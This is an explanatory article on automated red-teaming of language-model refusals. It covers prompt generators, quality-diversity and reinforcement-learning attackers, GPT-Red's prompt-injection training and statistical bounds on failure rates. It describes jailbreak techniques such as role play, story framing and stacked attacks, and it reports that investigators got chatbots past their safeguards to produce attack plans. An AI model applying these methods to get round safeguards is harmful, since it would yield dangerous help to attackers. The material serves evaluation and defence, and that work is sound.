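# Automated Red-Teaming of Language Model Refusals: Prompt Sampling, Coverage and Statistical Guarantees

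## What a refusal test samples from

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot built on one will try to answer most of what a user types. Developers train their models to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb, and a response that declines is called a refusal. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults before someone else does. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes red-teaming a language model as adversarially probing it for harmful outputs, by hand or by machine, and then changing the model so that it avoids them. In a refusal test, the red team asks for things the model should decline, in many wordings, and counts how often the model complies.

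Refusal is a learned tendency, not a rule that the program looks up, as the journalist Arthur Holland Michel pointed out in an October 2026 Technology Review article on how fallible refusals are. According to Guillaud's (2026) summary of the article in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »*, companies reward a model in training for refusing questions they consider dangerous and penalise it for refusing harmless ones too often. The model will then probably, but not certainly, refuse a question that is statistically close to a forbidden one. Companies therefore add classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous material, and hope that one layer will catch what another misses.

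A model's tendency to refuse depends on how a request is worded, so one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse a different wording. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives an example. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for information that would help someone plan an attack. At first the safeguards worked every time, and the platforms denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators then used common techniques to get around the safeguards, and each platform produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours, which a tester who stopped at the first refusal would have missed.

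A model can respond differently to the same prompt. Guillaud reports experiments in which the psychologist Ryan McBain repeatedly asked a leading model the same sensitive questions about suicide. The model usually refused, but occasionally did not.

People wrote the early tests by hand. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to talk a chatbot into behaving badly and rated their own success on a scale from 0 to 4. About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attempts, so the collection largely reflects what those workers thought of trying. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had automated the writing earlier that year. One language model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.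 The study tested for offensive remarks rather than help that a chatbot should refuse to give, but automated refusal tests still follow its three stages of generating, answering and classifying.

### One test, step by step

A test starts from a seed request, a plainly worded harmful request that the model should refuse, such as one to write a fake news story. Testers often take seed requests from public collections. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that the most reused collection was AdvBench, which contains 520 requests.

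The generator, which may be a simple program or another AI model, rewrites the seed request into a variant meant to obtain the same harmful answer. It might place the request inside a story, or add text to the end of it. The variant then goes to the target model. "Target model" here covers the language model together with its filters and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. A change to any of these makes a different target, and so testers have to decide which one they mean. For its safety index, published in December 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis queries proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs openly downloadable models without safety classifiers, since a motivated attacker would meet each in that form. (The index also counts harmless requests wrongly refused, because otherwise, as Artificial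 Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) points out, a model that refused everything would score highest.)

The target model returns a response, and a judge decides whether it is a failure, meaning that it gives harmful help the model should have withheld. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for stock refusal phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) express this sequence in symbols in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A transformation turns a seed request P into a variant P′, the target system L returns a response R = L(P′), and the judge J(R; P) gives 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. The judge assesses the response against P rather than P′, which matters because a model can follow a variant faithfully, by writing the requested story, without providing any of the help requested in P.

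The last step is to record the 1 or 0 and average over many runs. This average, the attack success rate (ASR), is hard to interpret unless the tester states its denominator. Suppose a team writes ten variants for each of 100 seed requests and finds 50 failures, each on a different seed request. The ASR is 5% if the denominator is attempts and 50% if it is seed requests.

### How many prompts there are

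Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 50-token prompt is about two or three sentences long. If each position can hold any token from a vocabulary of 100,000 (10^5), there are (10^5)^50 = 10^250 possible strings of that length.

Nearly all of these are gibberish. If about 20 tokens would plausibly continue the text at each step, there are 20^50, or about 10^65, fluent prompts. The 20 is a guess, but the count is still enormous with 10 plausible continuations (10^50) or 50 (about 10^85). Using the estimate of 20, a million tests cover one part in 10^59 of the fluent prompts and one part in 10^244 of all strings. Even a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than one in 10^38 of the fluent prompts. Real prompts can run to thousands of tokens, which makes the number of possible prompts far larger still.

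Manual and automated testing can both explore only a minute fraction of the possible prompts. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025) raise this as an objection to manual testing in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their own system found vulnerabilities 3.9 times as fast as manual testers with the same number of queries, which is a real gain in efficiency but does not increase the fraction explored.

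A refusal test can be informative even though it tries only a small fraction of possible prompts, just as a pollster can learn a good deal about a hundred million voters from a thousand of them. The accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. But a pollster can draw from a list of voters, and nobody has a list of prompts that gives each one the appropriate weight. Testers instead use a generator, which produces some prompts often, others rarely and most never. The test samples from the generator's sampling distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which it produces each prompt.

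The choice of question distribution can affect the measured failure rate more than any other factor. When Perez and colleagues had a language model write questions from a simple instruction, 3.7% of the questions drew offensive replies. When they trained the question-writer to provoke such replies, the figure rose above 40%, though the chatbot and the classifier were the same. A failure rate is defined only relative to a distribution of questions, so neither figure is the chatbot's true rate.

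Coverage is the extent to which a test has reached what it was supposed to reach. As a share of all possible prompts, it is practically zero for any test, so it cannot distinguish a careful test from a careless one. Coverage is useful when it measures either how much of what a given generator tends to produce has already appeared in the sample, or how many categories on a chosen list the test has reached.

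Wei and colleagues do the latter, with six categories of threat, including data exfiltration and the misuse of tools. They define coverage as the share of these categories in which at least one prompt scored above a detection threshold. One successful prompt in each category is therefore enough for full coverage, no matter how many more are tried. If the target model had no weaknesses, coverage would stay at zero however long the testing went on. This definition may suit a search for vulnerabilities, but it would be a poor measure of how thorough a test was when it found none.

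### Where chance enters

Anyone who runs the same test twice can get two different results, and the difference can arise at three points: the generator draws a prompt, the target model draws a response, and the judge reaches a verdict. For a single seed request, the expected ASR per attempt is

Σₓ q(x) Σᵧ L(y | x) J(y)

where q(x) is the probability that the generator produces prompt x, L(y | x) is the probability that the target model answers it with response y, and J(y) is the probability that the judge marks y as a failure. If the judge never erred, the inner sum would be the prompt's elicitation probability: the chance that this one fixed prompt produces a failure when the model answers it once.

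The most obvious source of variation is which prompts are drawn. Another run of the generator produces different variants, just as another fifty prolific crowdworkers would have produced a different dataset for Ganguli and colleagues.

The response varies because a language model normally picks each token at random from a weighted set of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how readily it picks the less likely ones, and a number called the random seed fixes the sequence of random picks. *The Instability of Safety* (December 2025) examines refusals that prove inconsistent when these two settings change. Ganguli and colleagues used the randomness by showing their workers two responses at every turn, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad one.

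An average over prompts can hide this variation. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures and estimated each prompt's probability of success. The average stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the spread of the individual probabilities changed a great deal. If one model always answers 10% of harmful prompts and never answers the rest, and another answers every harmful prompt 10% of the time, a test with one attempt per prompt gives both an expected ASR of 10%. With 20 attempts per prompt, the first model still answers only 10% of prompts, while the second answers about 88% at least once.

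To separate variation between prompts from variation between responses to the same prompt, a tester has to sample both repeatedly. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) does this for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using 400 harmful prompts, 100 altered versions of each and 300 responses to every version, for a total of 12 million responses. According to one widely used classifier, all but 2 of the 400 prompts had at least one success. However, repetition reduces uncertainty only about whatever is repeated, so 300 responses to one prompt give a close estimate of that prompt's elicitation probability but no information about prompts the generator has yet to write.

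The measured success rate also depends on how the responses are judged. On those same 12 million responses, the success rate per response is 0.044, 0.003 or 0.0012 depending on the judging, a range of more than thirtyfold. Wan and colleagues found a smaller spread when they gave eight judges the same responses from two models under one automated attack. With one attempt per seed request, the judges' ASRs ran from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. The judges differ partly because they use different criteria. For example, one response to a request for fake news was an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla. A rule that searches for refusal phrases finds none and counts the response as a successful attack, whereas a person may reasonably decide that the joke is harmless.

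Much of this is choice rather than chance. A phrase-matching rule always gives the same verdict on the same response, so running it again will not expose its mistakes. A language model used as a judge can add randomness, since it too samples its answers. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines that randomness by varying the judge's temperature and the number of evaluations, and also examines the randomness in generating the attack. A tester who ignores either source may attribute a change to the target model when it came from the judge or the attack generation.

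### What a result can be evidence for

People use refusal tests to conclude that a failure exists, that failures occur at a certain rate, or that no failure exists.

The easiest claim to establish is that a failure exists, because one confirmed failure is enough, however the tester found the prompt. The GAO's result supports a claim of this kind. Its investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, so a lenient judge is unlikely to explain the result. But their four successes on four platforms do not establish a failure rate of 100%, or any other rate, because the investigators were working towards a success rather than drawing prompts at random from a stated distribution.

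A claim about a rate needs much more support. Chouldechova and colleagues compare an ASR to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Those rates support a claim about future patients only if the patients in the trial resemble them. The comparison would also be invalid if the researchers had measured survival at two years in one group and at three in the other. They argue that comparisons of ASRs often have this second flaw. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which the tester has to define by stating what counts as success, which distribution the harmful requests come from, and the conditions and resources the attacker works with. Two ASRs that differ on these points may both be accurate and still not be comparable. More data will not help, because they estimate different probabilities.

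Sampling cannot establish that a model has no failures. A sample without failures can only support the claim that they are rarer than some stated rate when prompts come from a stated distribution, and how low that rate can go depends on the number of tests. Perez and colleagues wrote that if none of the generated questions draws out harmful behaviour, that is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". There are too many possible prompts to test them all, and because responses are random, testing could miss failures even if there were only one prompt. Suppose a prompt has a one in ten thousand chance of eliciting a harmful answer each time it is sent. A tester who tries it a thousand times has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals, but a public chatbot that receives it a million times will answer it about a hundred times.

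## How generators choose which prompts to try

A refusal test can find only the failures that its generator's prompts trigger. Some generators draw every prompt from one distribution, regardless of the target model's answers. Others use those answers to decide what to try next. Generators that adapt in this way usually find failures faster, but the failures tend to be similar, and the success rate is harder to interpret.

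### Generators that do not learn

The simplest generator is a language model with an instruction. Perez and colleagues gave theirs the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it write the first item. They repeated this with fresh random seeds until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot's answers had no influence on later questions, so the sampling distribution was the same at the end of the run as at the start. (Strictly, they kept only one copy of each question, so a question that the model wrote a hundred times counted no more than one it wrote once.)

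That distribution reflects the tendencies of the model that writes the prompts. Perez and colleagues point out that a biased model puts more probability on some topics and groups of people than on others, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to reach the neglected ones. Generating more questions helps with a topic that comes up once in ten thousand questions, but not with a style of attack that the model would practically never produce from that instruction.

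Adding examples to the instruction changes which questions the generator tends to write. In a second method, Perez and colleagues added five questions from the first batch to the instruction, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. They weighted each question by e^(r/0.1), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive, so a question with r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often and were about as varied as the old ones. The chatbot's earlier replies influenced this generator, but it is also fixed because the pool of examples did not change after the first batch.

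A generator can also work without a language model, by taking an existing prompt and replacing words, misspelling them or changing capitals at random. Staying close to existing prompts can save queries. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier method that gained efficiency by only replacing words in a given pool of prompts. However, the resulting prompts are all similar to the ones they started from. Capitalising each letter of a 200-letter request at random gives 2^200, or about 10^60, variants, all with the same words in the same order. A tester who tried a million of them would learn a lot about how the target model handles odd capitals, but nothing about how it handles role play.

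### Mutation and selection

An evolutionary generator alters the prompts that worked best and keeps the best of the results. If it scores prompts only by how harmful the responses are, it can keep selecting the same family of effective attacks, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Quality-diversity search addresses this by keeping the best prompt of each kind, so that a strong prompt competes only with others of its kind.

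Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought this idea to language models. They adapted MAP-Elites, a 2015 algorithm that stores one solution in each cell of a grid. Their grid had ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play, along the other. A language model wrote some initial prompts to fill it, and the program then repeated these steps 2,000 times:

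1. Pick a stored prompt at random, as the parent.
2. Pick a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose stored prompts are weak. (The measure of strength is the probability that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gives to the response being unsafe.)
3. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the parent twice, first for the new risk category and then for the new attack style.
4. Throw the result away if its wording overlaps too much with the parent's. Otherwise send it to the target model.
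5. Have a judge model compare the response with the response to the prompt that already occupies the cell, and decide which is more unsafe. The judge votes several times, with the order swapped.
6. If the new prompt wins, put it in the cell in place of the old one.

The parent prompt usually comes from another part of the grid, so a prompt that works for fraud can become the starting point for one about hacking. Samvelyan and colleagues tested two versions without this feature, and both did worse. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other mutated prompts only within their own cell.

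The original MAP-Elites mutates a solution, then works out which cell the result belongs in. Choosing the cell in advance removes the need for a classifier and prevents the mutator from neglecting whole categories. However, a prompt's label then records what the mutator was told to write, which may differ from what it wrote.

Removing the overlap filter in step 4 raised the share of final prompts that succeeded from 92% to 99%, but it also made the prompts much more alike. Their self-BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search copied its most effective prompts into many cells. A full grid can therefore contain far fewer distinct attacks than it has cells.

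The 92% is the share of the 100 stored prompts that succeeded after 2,000 rounds of discarding weaker ones, so it is a poor guide to how often the prompts tried along the way succeeded. The stored prompts also did not have to obtain any particular piece of help. When Samvelyan and colleagues used the method on 100 specific harmful behaviours, with 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, Llama Guard classified 66 prompts as successful, covering 41 behaviours, and a stricter classifier found 8, covering 7.

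Later methods changed what the search stores and how it groups prompts. Ruby Teaming added a memory dimension to the grid to discourage the generator from repeating itself, according to *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026). *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) produces a varied set of attackers rather than a varied set of prompts, as Rainbow Teaming did. The 2026 speciation method drops the grid and groups prompts into species by the compatibility of their text. Testers therefore don't have to list the kinds of attack in advance, but similar text is an imperfect guide to whether two attacks exploit the same weakness.

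### Why reward for success narrows the search

The mutator in Rainbow Teaming does not improve as it rewrites prompts, whereas reinforcement learning trains the generator. The generator writes prompts, the target model answers them, a judge scores the answers, and a training step makes the wording of the high-scoring prompts more probable. This produces both a set of prompts and a new generator.

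In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that a trained generator can become repetitive. The one that pushed their failure rate above 40% used the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions, because asking people what they would do if they were invisible worked well. This happened even though they had added a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as, to keep it from settling on a single question.

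The arithmetic of the reward explains the pattern. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to attack a smaller one, Phi-4-mini. For each of 96 harmful requests the generator wrote 16 variants, and each variant i received a reward rᵢ of 1 if the judge called it a success and 0 if not. The training step weighted each variant by its advantage,

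Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A success with an overused technique earns exactly as much as a success with a new one.

A technique with a small advantage can then come to dominate. Suppose a generator uses techniques A and B equally often, and A succeeds 30% of the time and B 20%. As a simplification, suppose each round of training sets each technique's share of prompts in proportion to its successes in the last round. The ratio of A to B grows by half each round, and after ten rounds A makes up 98% of the prompts. The overall success rate has risen only from 25% to just under 30%, and the generator now rarely tries B, although the target model is still just as vulnerable to it.

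Tava measured the narrowing as the average distance between variants of the same request, using numerical representations of their meaning. After 24 updates to the generator, this distance was between 61% and 63% of its initial value in all three runs. In two runs it first rose, in one of them to 1.66 times its initial value.

The target model was also learning during these runs, so it might have caused the narrowing by closing off one technique after another. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava's follow-up, tested this by leaving the target model unchanged in one run. The narrowing came sooner: after 12 updates the spread was down to 50%, compared with 89% when the target model was learning too. The target model's learning therefore seems to delay the narrowing rather than cause it. Tava also found an advantage that the reward could amplify. Variants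 that most resembled an earlier success succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure. Each condition had only one run, though, and changes in prompt length account for part of the measured decline.

Attack success and diversity can rise together. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the more successful trained models also tended to produce more diverse attacks, although successful attacks from the untrained model were on average slightly more diverse than those from the best trained ones. A generator that rarely succeeds may have few successful attacks to compare.

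### GPT-Red

The largest published case is GPT-Red, an attack model that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. Its main purpose is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. The generator still has to choose what to try, although prompt injection is a different failure from answering a harmful request.

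*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop in which a program picks a scenario, a goal for the attacker and a target model. The attacker, GPT-Red, drafts an attack, tries it on the target, reads the result and revises. It submits a final version when it judges the attack ready or runs out of time. GPT-Red is rewarded if the final version works within the rules, and the target is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Training then updates both models.

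In preliminary experiments with a single target model, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Collapse was more likely when only the attacker was learning, which agrees with Tava's result. To prevent it, they trained the attacker against many target models, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them. They then trained an early version against nine fixed models and replayed the attacks it found for each model against the other eight. Many failed to transfer, so the attacker had tailored its attacks to the target. This is good evidence that the attacker did not rely on one universal attack, but weaker evidence that it found many techniques, since prompts tailored to different models may still use the same idea.

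According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of a public prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red had less training on getting past refusals. For those tasks, Wallace and colleagues reward the attacker according to how close the response comes to a maximally harmful answer. They reject variants that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for something like a translation, and variants that don't resemble a plausible conversation. These filters are sensible, but they exclude whole regions of prompts from the test.

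### Attempts to widen the search

One remedy is to reward variety, either by adding a second reward that grows the more a prompt differs from earlier ones or by penalising similarity. The generator can earn this reward through superficial changes. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) cite work in which attackers raised their diversity scores by changing case and adding irrelevant opening text. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports a subtler version, in which attackers satisfied the diversity term by rewording a few strategies. The extra reward can also destabilise training. In the general-purpose red-teaming study, it sometimes produced a generator that was both more successful and more varied, but some runs collapsed and produced very poor generators.

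The natural response is to reward new strategies instead of new wordings. *PIPETTE* keeps a dictionary of the strategies found so far and rewards the generator for attacks that the dictionary does not cover. The dictionary changes during training because the generator could exploit a fixed one. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google DeepMind's red-teaming system for Gemini 4 is likewise rewarded for finding new manipulation techniques. How well these rewards work depends on how accurately a program identifies whether two attacks use the same strategy.

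Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change the goal of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which a generator can do by repeating its single best prompt. A GFlowNet instead learns to produce each prompt x with probability

q(x) = R(x) / Z

where R(x) is the prompt's reward and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If prompts using technique A have a reward of 0.3 and equally many prompts using technique B have a reward of 0.2, a perfectly trained GFlowNet uses them in a ratio of 60 to 40 and stays there.

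The difficulty is that nobody can compute Z, since it is a sum over an astronomical number of prompts. The usual training method estimates it along the way, and a poor estimate can make the generator collapse after all. Kwon and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing prompts in pairs. For prompts x₁ and x₂, their method minimises

[log(q(x₁)/q(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

in which Z cancels out. They also ignore pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because that difference may be noise, and give no reward to gibberish, which toxicity classifiers sometimes score at 0.2 or 0.3. In their tests on toxic responses, the number of unique attacks rose from 17 with the earlier method to 134, and 92% of attacks succeeded. Even a perfect GFlowNet spreads itself over prompts rather than techniques, however. If all working prompts have the same reward, a technique with a million workable wordings gets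 a million times the share of a technique with one.

Other designs build in variety before they search for attacks that work. OpenAI has acknowledged that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that fail. To get both novelty and success, the system in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) first generates a diverse list of goals and then looks for an effective attack for each. Damianakis and Psounis start from a published list of 132 ways to construct a prompt injection, grouped into 34 techniques. Their program, AutoPI, writes one attack of each kind for every scenario and then reworks the ones that fail.

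AutoPI can also run as a narrow search, which allows an unusually direct measurement of the trade-off between success rate and variety of techniques. With up to 529 attempts per scenario against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, reworking one strong known attack succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios, and the successful attacks used 20 of the 34 techniques. Sweeping the whole list succeeded in only 42.9% of scenarios, but the successful attacks used 31 techniques. On a second benchmark, where the known attack was weak, the narrow search succeeded in 12 of 41 scenarios and the sweep in 14.

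A narrow search may be enough to show that the target model can fail, but the techniques it misses matter more if the attacks will be used as training data. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which the training attacks clustered on two templates. Training a model on these attacks raised its failure rate on an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Agents that combine strategies

An agent-based generator treats existing attack methods as tools and chooses which to use on each request. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes either a specific harmful request or a broad risk category, which it breaks down into concrete test cases. People supplied the first four attacks in its library. An agent added eight more by searching recent research papers, writing code for the promising attacks and testing them.

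For each test case, a second agent looks up similar earlier cases and each attack's record, including its success rate and cost, then chooses an attack to apply. The target model responds and a judge scores the response. If the attempt fails, the agent can add another attack on top of the first. A separate check replaces test cases that have drifted from the original subject. The output is a set of attack prompts and a record of which combinations worked.

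AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection, when attacking Llama-3.1-70B, and on 28% when attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024. In the same comparison, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 18% and 0%, far below the 90% its developers reported for other models. Much of that gap probably comes from the stricter task, since each attack had to obtain the specific help requested.

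Most of AutoRedTeamer's success depends on how it chooses attacks. With GPT-4o as the target model, it succeeded on 69% of requests with its memory, 43% without it, and 12% when it picked attacks at random from the same library. Zhou and colleagues found that the mix of attacks it chose shifted considerably between the first and last tenths of the requests, as the memory filled up. Shuffling the requests could therefore change which ones succeed, even with the same target model and library.

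### When a failure rate exists

A fixed generator draws every prompt from one distribution q(x), so the ASR per attempt estimates a single probability, and more draws bring the estimate closer to it. With a generator that learns, the distribution at attempt t, qₜ(x), depends on the results of all earlier attempts. Each attempt then has its own probability of failure, and the average over the run depends on when the tester stops.

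Tava's three runs show how large the effect can be. The median share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.2% over the first three updates to 40.1% over the last three. Over each full run, the shares were 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%. Each run contained 36,864 attempts, so if these had been independent draws from one distribution, the three figures should have agreed to within about a percentage point. They differ by up to 16 points because the generator learned different things in each run, against a target model that was also changing, so none of them is the failure rate of Phi-4-mini. Each run also used its own selection of 96 requests, which may explain some of the difference.

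A tester who wants a success rate can stop the learning and draw a fresh sample. Tava did this after every update by having the generator write eight variants for each of 26 requests kept out of training and sending them to the original target model. This gives a proper rate for that version of the generator. The sample needs to be fresh because a search keeps prompts partly by chance. A prompt that works half the time is more likely to be kept if it happened to work when it was judged, so the successes recorded during the search will tend to overstate how often the same prompts work again.

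Another option is to treat a whole search as a single draw. GPT-Red may query the target model many times before it submits an attack, and the queries within one search are not independent. But if the generator starts each search afresh, with the same query limit and a randomly chosen scenario, the share of searches that succeed is a well-defined rate. This rate should be reported with the query limit, because Wallace and colleagues found that success increases with the number of queries, and faster when the attacker can learn from each reply than when the attempts are independent. AutoRedTeamer does not start each search afresh, because its memory carries over from one request to the next.

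Even a well-defined success rate applies only to the version of the generator used to measure it. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts that Rainbow Teaming had found. On 300 similar prompts held back from training, the ASR fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the final prompts succeeded. OpenAI reports that direct prompt injections by GPT-Red succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. However, GPT-Red had finished its own training before OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and an attacker that kept learning against the new model might do better.

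In Tava's design, the generator learns nothing when all 16 variants fail, because each gets an advantage of zero and the program skips the update when too few variants carry any signal. If the target model had refused everything, the generator would never have changed, and all its prompts would have been draws from the original distribution. A clean result from this kind of training is therefore no stronger than one from the untrained generator, however much computation the tester had set aside for learning. An attacker that learns from its failures, as AutoPI and GPT-Red do, would have moved on to other prompts. Its clean result covers a wider range of prompts, but the tester cannot treat the attempts as repeated draws from one distribution.

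## What a count of failures says about the failure rate

If a fixed generator draws every prompt independently from one distribution, a tester can calculate from the number of failures how high the failure rate for that distribution could plausibly be. The simplest case is a test with no failures. Let p be the probability that the next prompt produces a failure, averaged over the prompts the generator might write and the responses the target model might give. The probability that n independent prompts produce no failure is then

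(1 − p)^n

The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of error can rule out every p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate left solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n once n reaches a few dozen. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

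Suppose a tester sends 10,000 independent prompts and finds no failures. The exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.02995%, which the rule of three approximates as 0.03%. A model that failed at that rate would produce about 3,000 failures in 10 million prompts from the same distribution. The true number could be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 3,000 at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence level to 99% raises the bound to 0.046%. These bounds assume that the judge misses no failures.

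The result means that if the true failure rate were 0.03% or more, at most 5% of such tests would find no failures. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.03%, because the calculation does not account for how plausible different rates were before the test.

### When some prompts fail

The usual way to put error bars on a test score does not work when failures are this rare. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts, and the 95% interval is s plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method is sensible for a test with plenty of right and wrong answers, but with no failures, s and the standard error are both 0. The interval then runs from 0 to 0, even though 10,000 prompts cannot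 prove that the model never fails.

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by extending the zero-failure argument to any count. Suppose k of n prompts fail. For a two-sided 95% interval, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would be only 2.5% likely, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would be only 2.5% likely. The upper limit p therefore solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

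where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. A tester who only wants an upper bound can put the whole 5% on that side. For 10,000 prompts, the results are as follows.

| Failures | Observed rate | One-sided 95% upper bound | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% | 0% to 0.037% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% | 0.016% to 0.117% |
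| 20 | 0.20% | 0.291% | 0.122% to 0.309% |

Two careful reports can give different bounds for the same test with no failures, because one may use a one-sided bound and the other a two-sided bound, as the first row shows. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which gives about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Both are valid, but a reader comparing two bounds needs to know which convention each follows.

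Nazeri and colleagues also use the interval to bound the elicitation probability of a single fixed prompt. They send the prompt many times, so their n counts responses rather than prompts. In their example, they saw no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7, and the lower limit stayed at zero. They saw four at a temperature of 1.0, and the limits jumped with each one.

### The chance of finding a rare failure

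Before running a test, a tester can use the same formula to ask how likely it is to find anything. If failures occur at rate p, the detection probability is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 10,000 prompts, the zero-failure bound is 0.03%, the failure rate at which the test has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, or about 100 failures in 10 million prompts, the same test finds a failure only 9.5% of the time. Kaur calculates that raising this chance to 95% takes 299,572 prompts. Every tenfold drop in the failure rate multiplies the number of prompts needed by about ten.

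Existing collections of requests are large enough to detect common failures but much too small to detect rare ones reliably. The 520 requests in AdvBench have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one failure if the failure rate is 1%, but only a 41% chance if the rate is 0.1%.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. Suppose an old model fails on 1% of prompts and a new one on 0.5%. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With AdvBench, the chance is only 23%. A tester can therefore have enough prompts to show that a model's failure rate is probably below 1%, but too few to show that it fails less often than its predecessor.

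Kaur also uses a likelihood ratio to measure how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two particular failure rates. The ratio is the probability of the result at one rate divided by its probability at the other. With 10,000 prompts, a clean result is about 150 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.05 times as likely at 1 in 200,000 as at 1 in 100,000, so it should barely change someone's belief about which of those two rates is correct.

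A single failure can be evidence that a model's failure rate is low. On average, 520 prompts would produce about five failures at a failure rate of 1%, and between two and three at 0.5%. Seeing exactly one failure is about seven times as likely at the lower rate, and seeing none is about 14 times as likely. But if one failure would be a catastrophe, the important question is whether the model can fail at all, and a confirmed failure shows that it can.

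### When the variants are related

Most refusal tests use many variants of each seed request. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds less information than a refusal of an unrelated request would.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. Their correction is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. With m observations in every group,

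design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would estimate the failure rate equally well.

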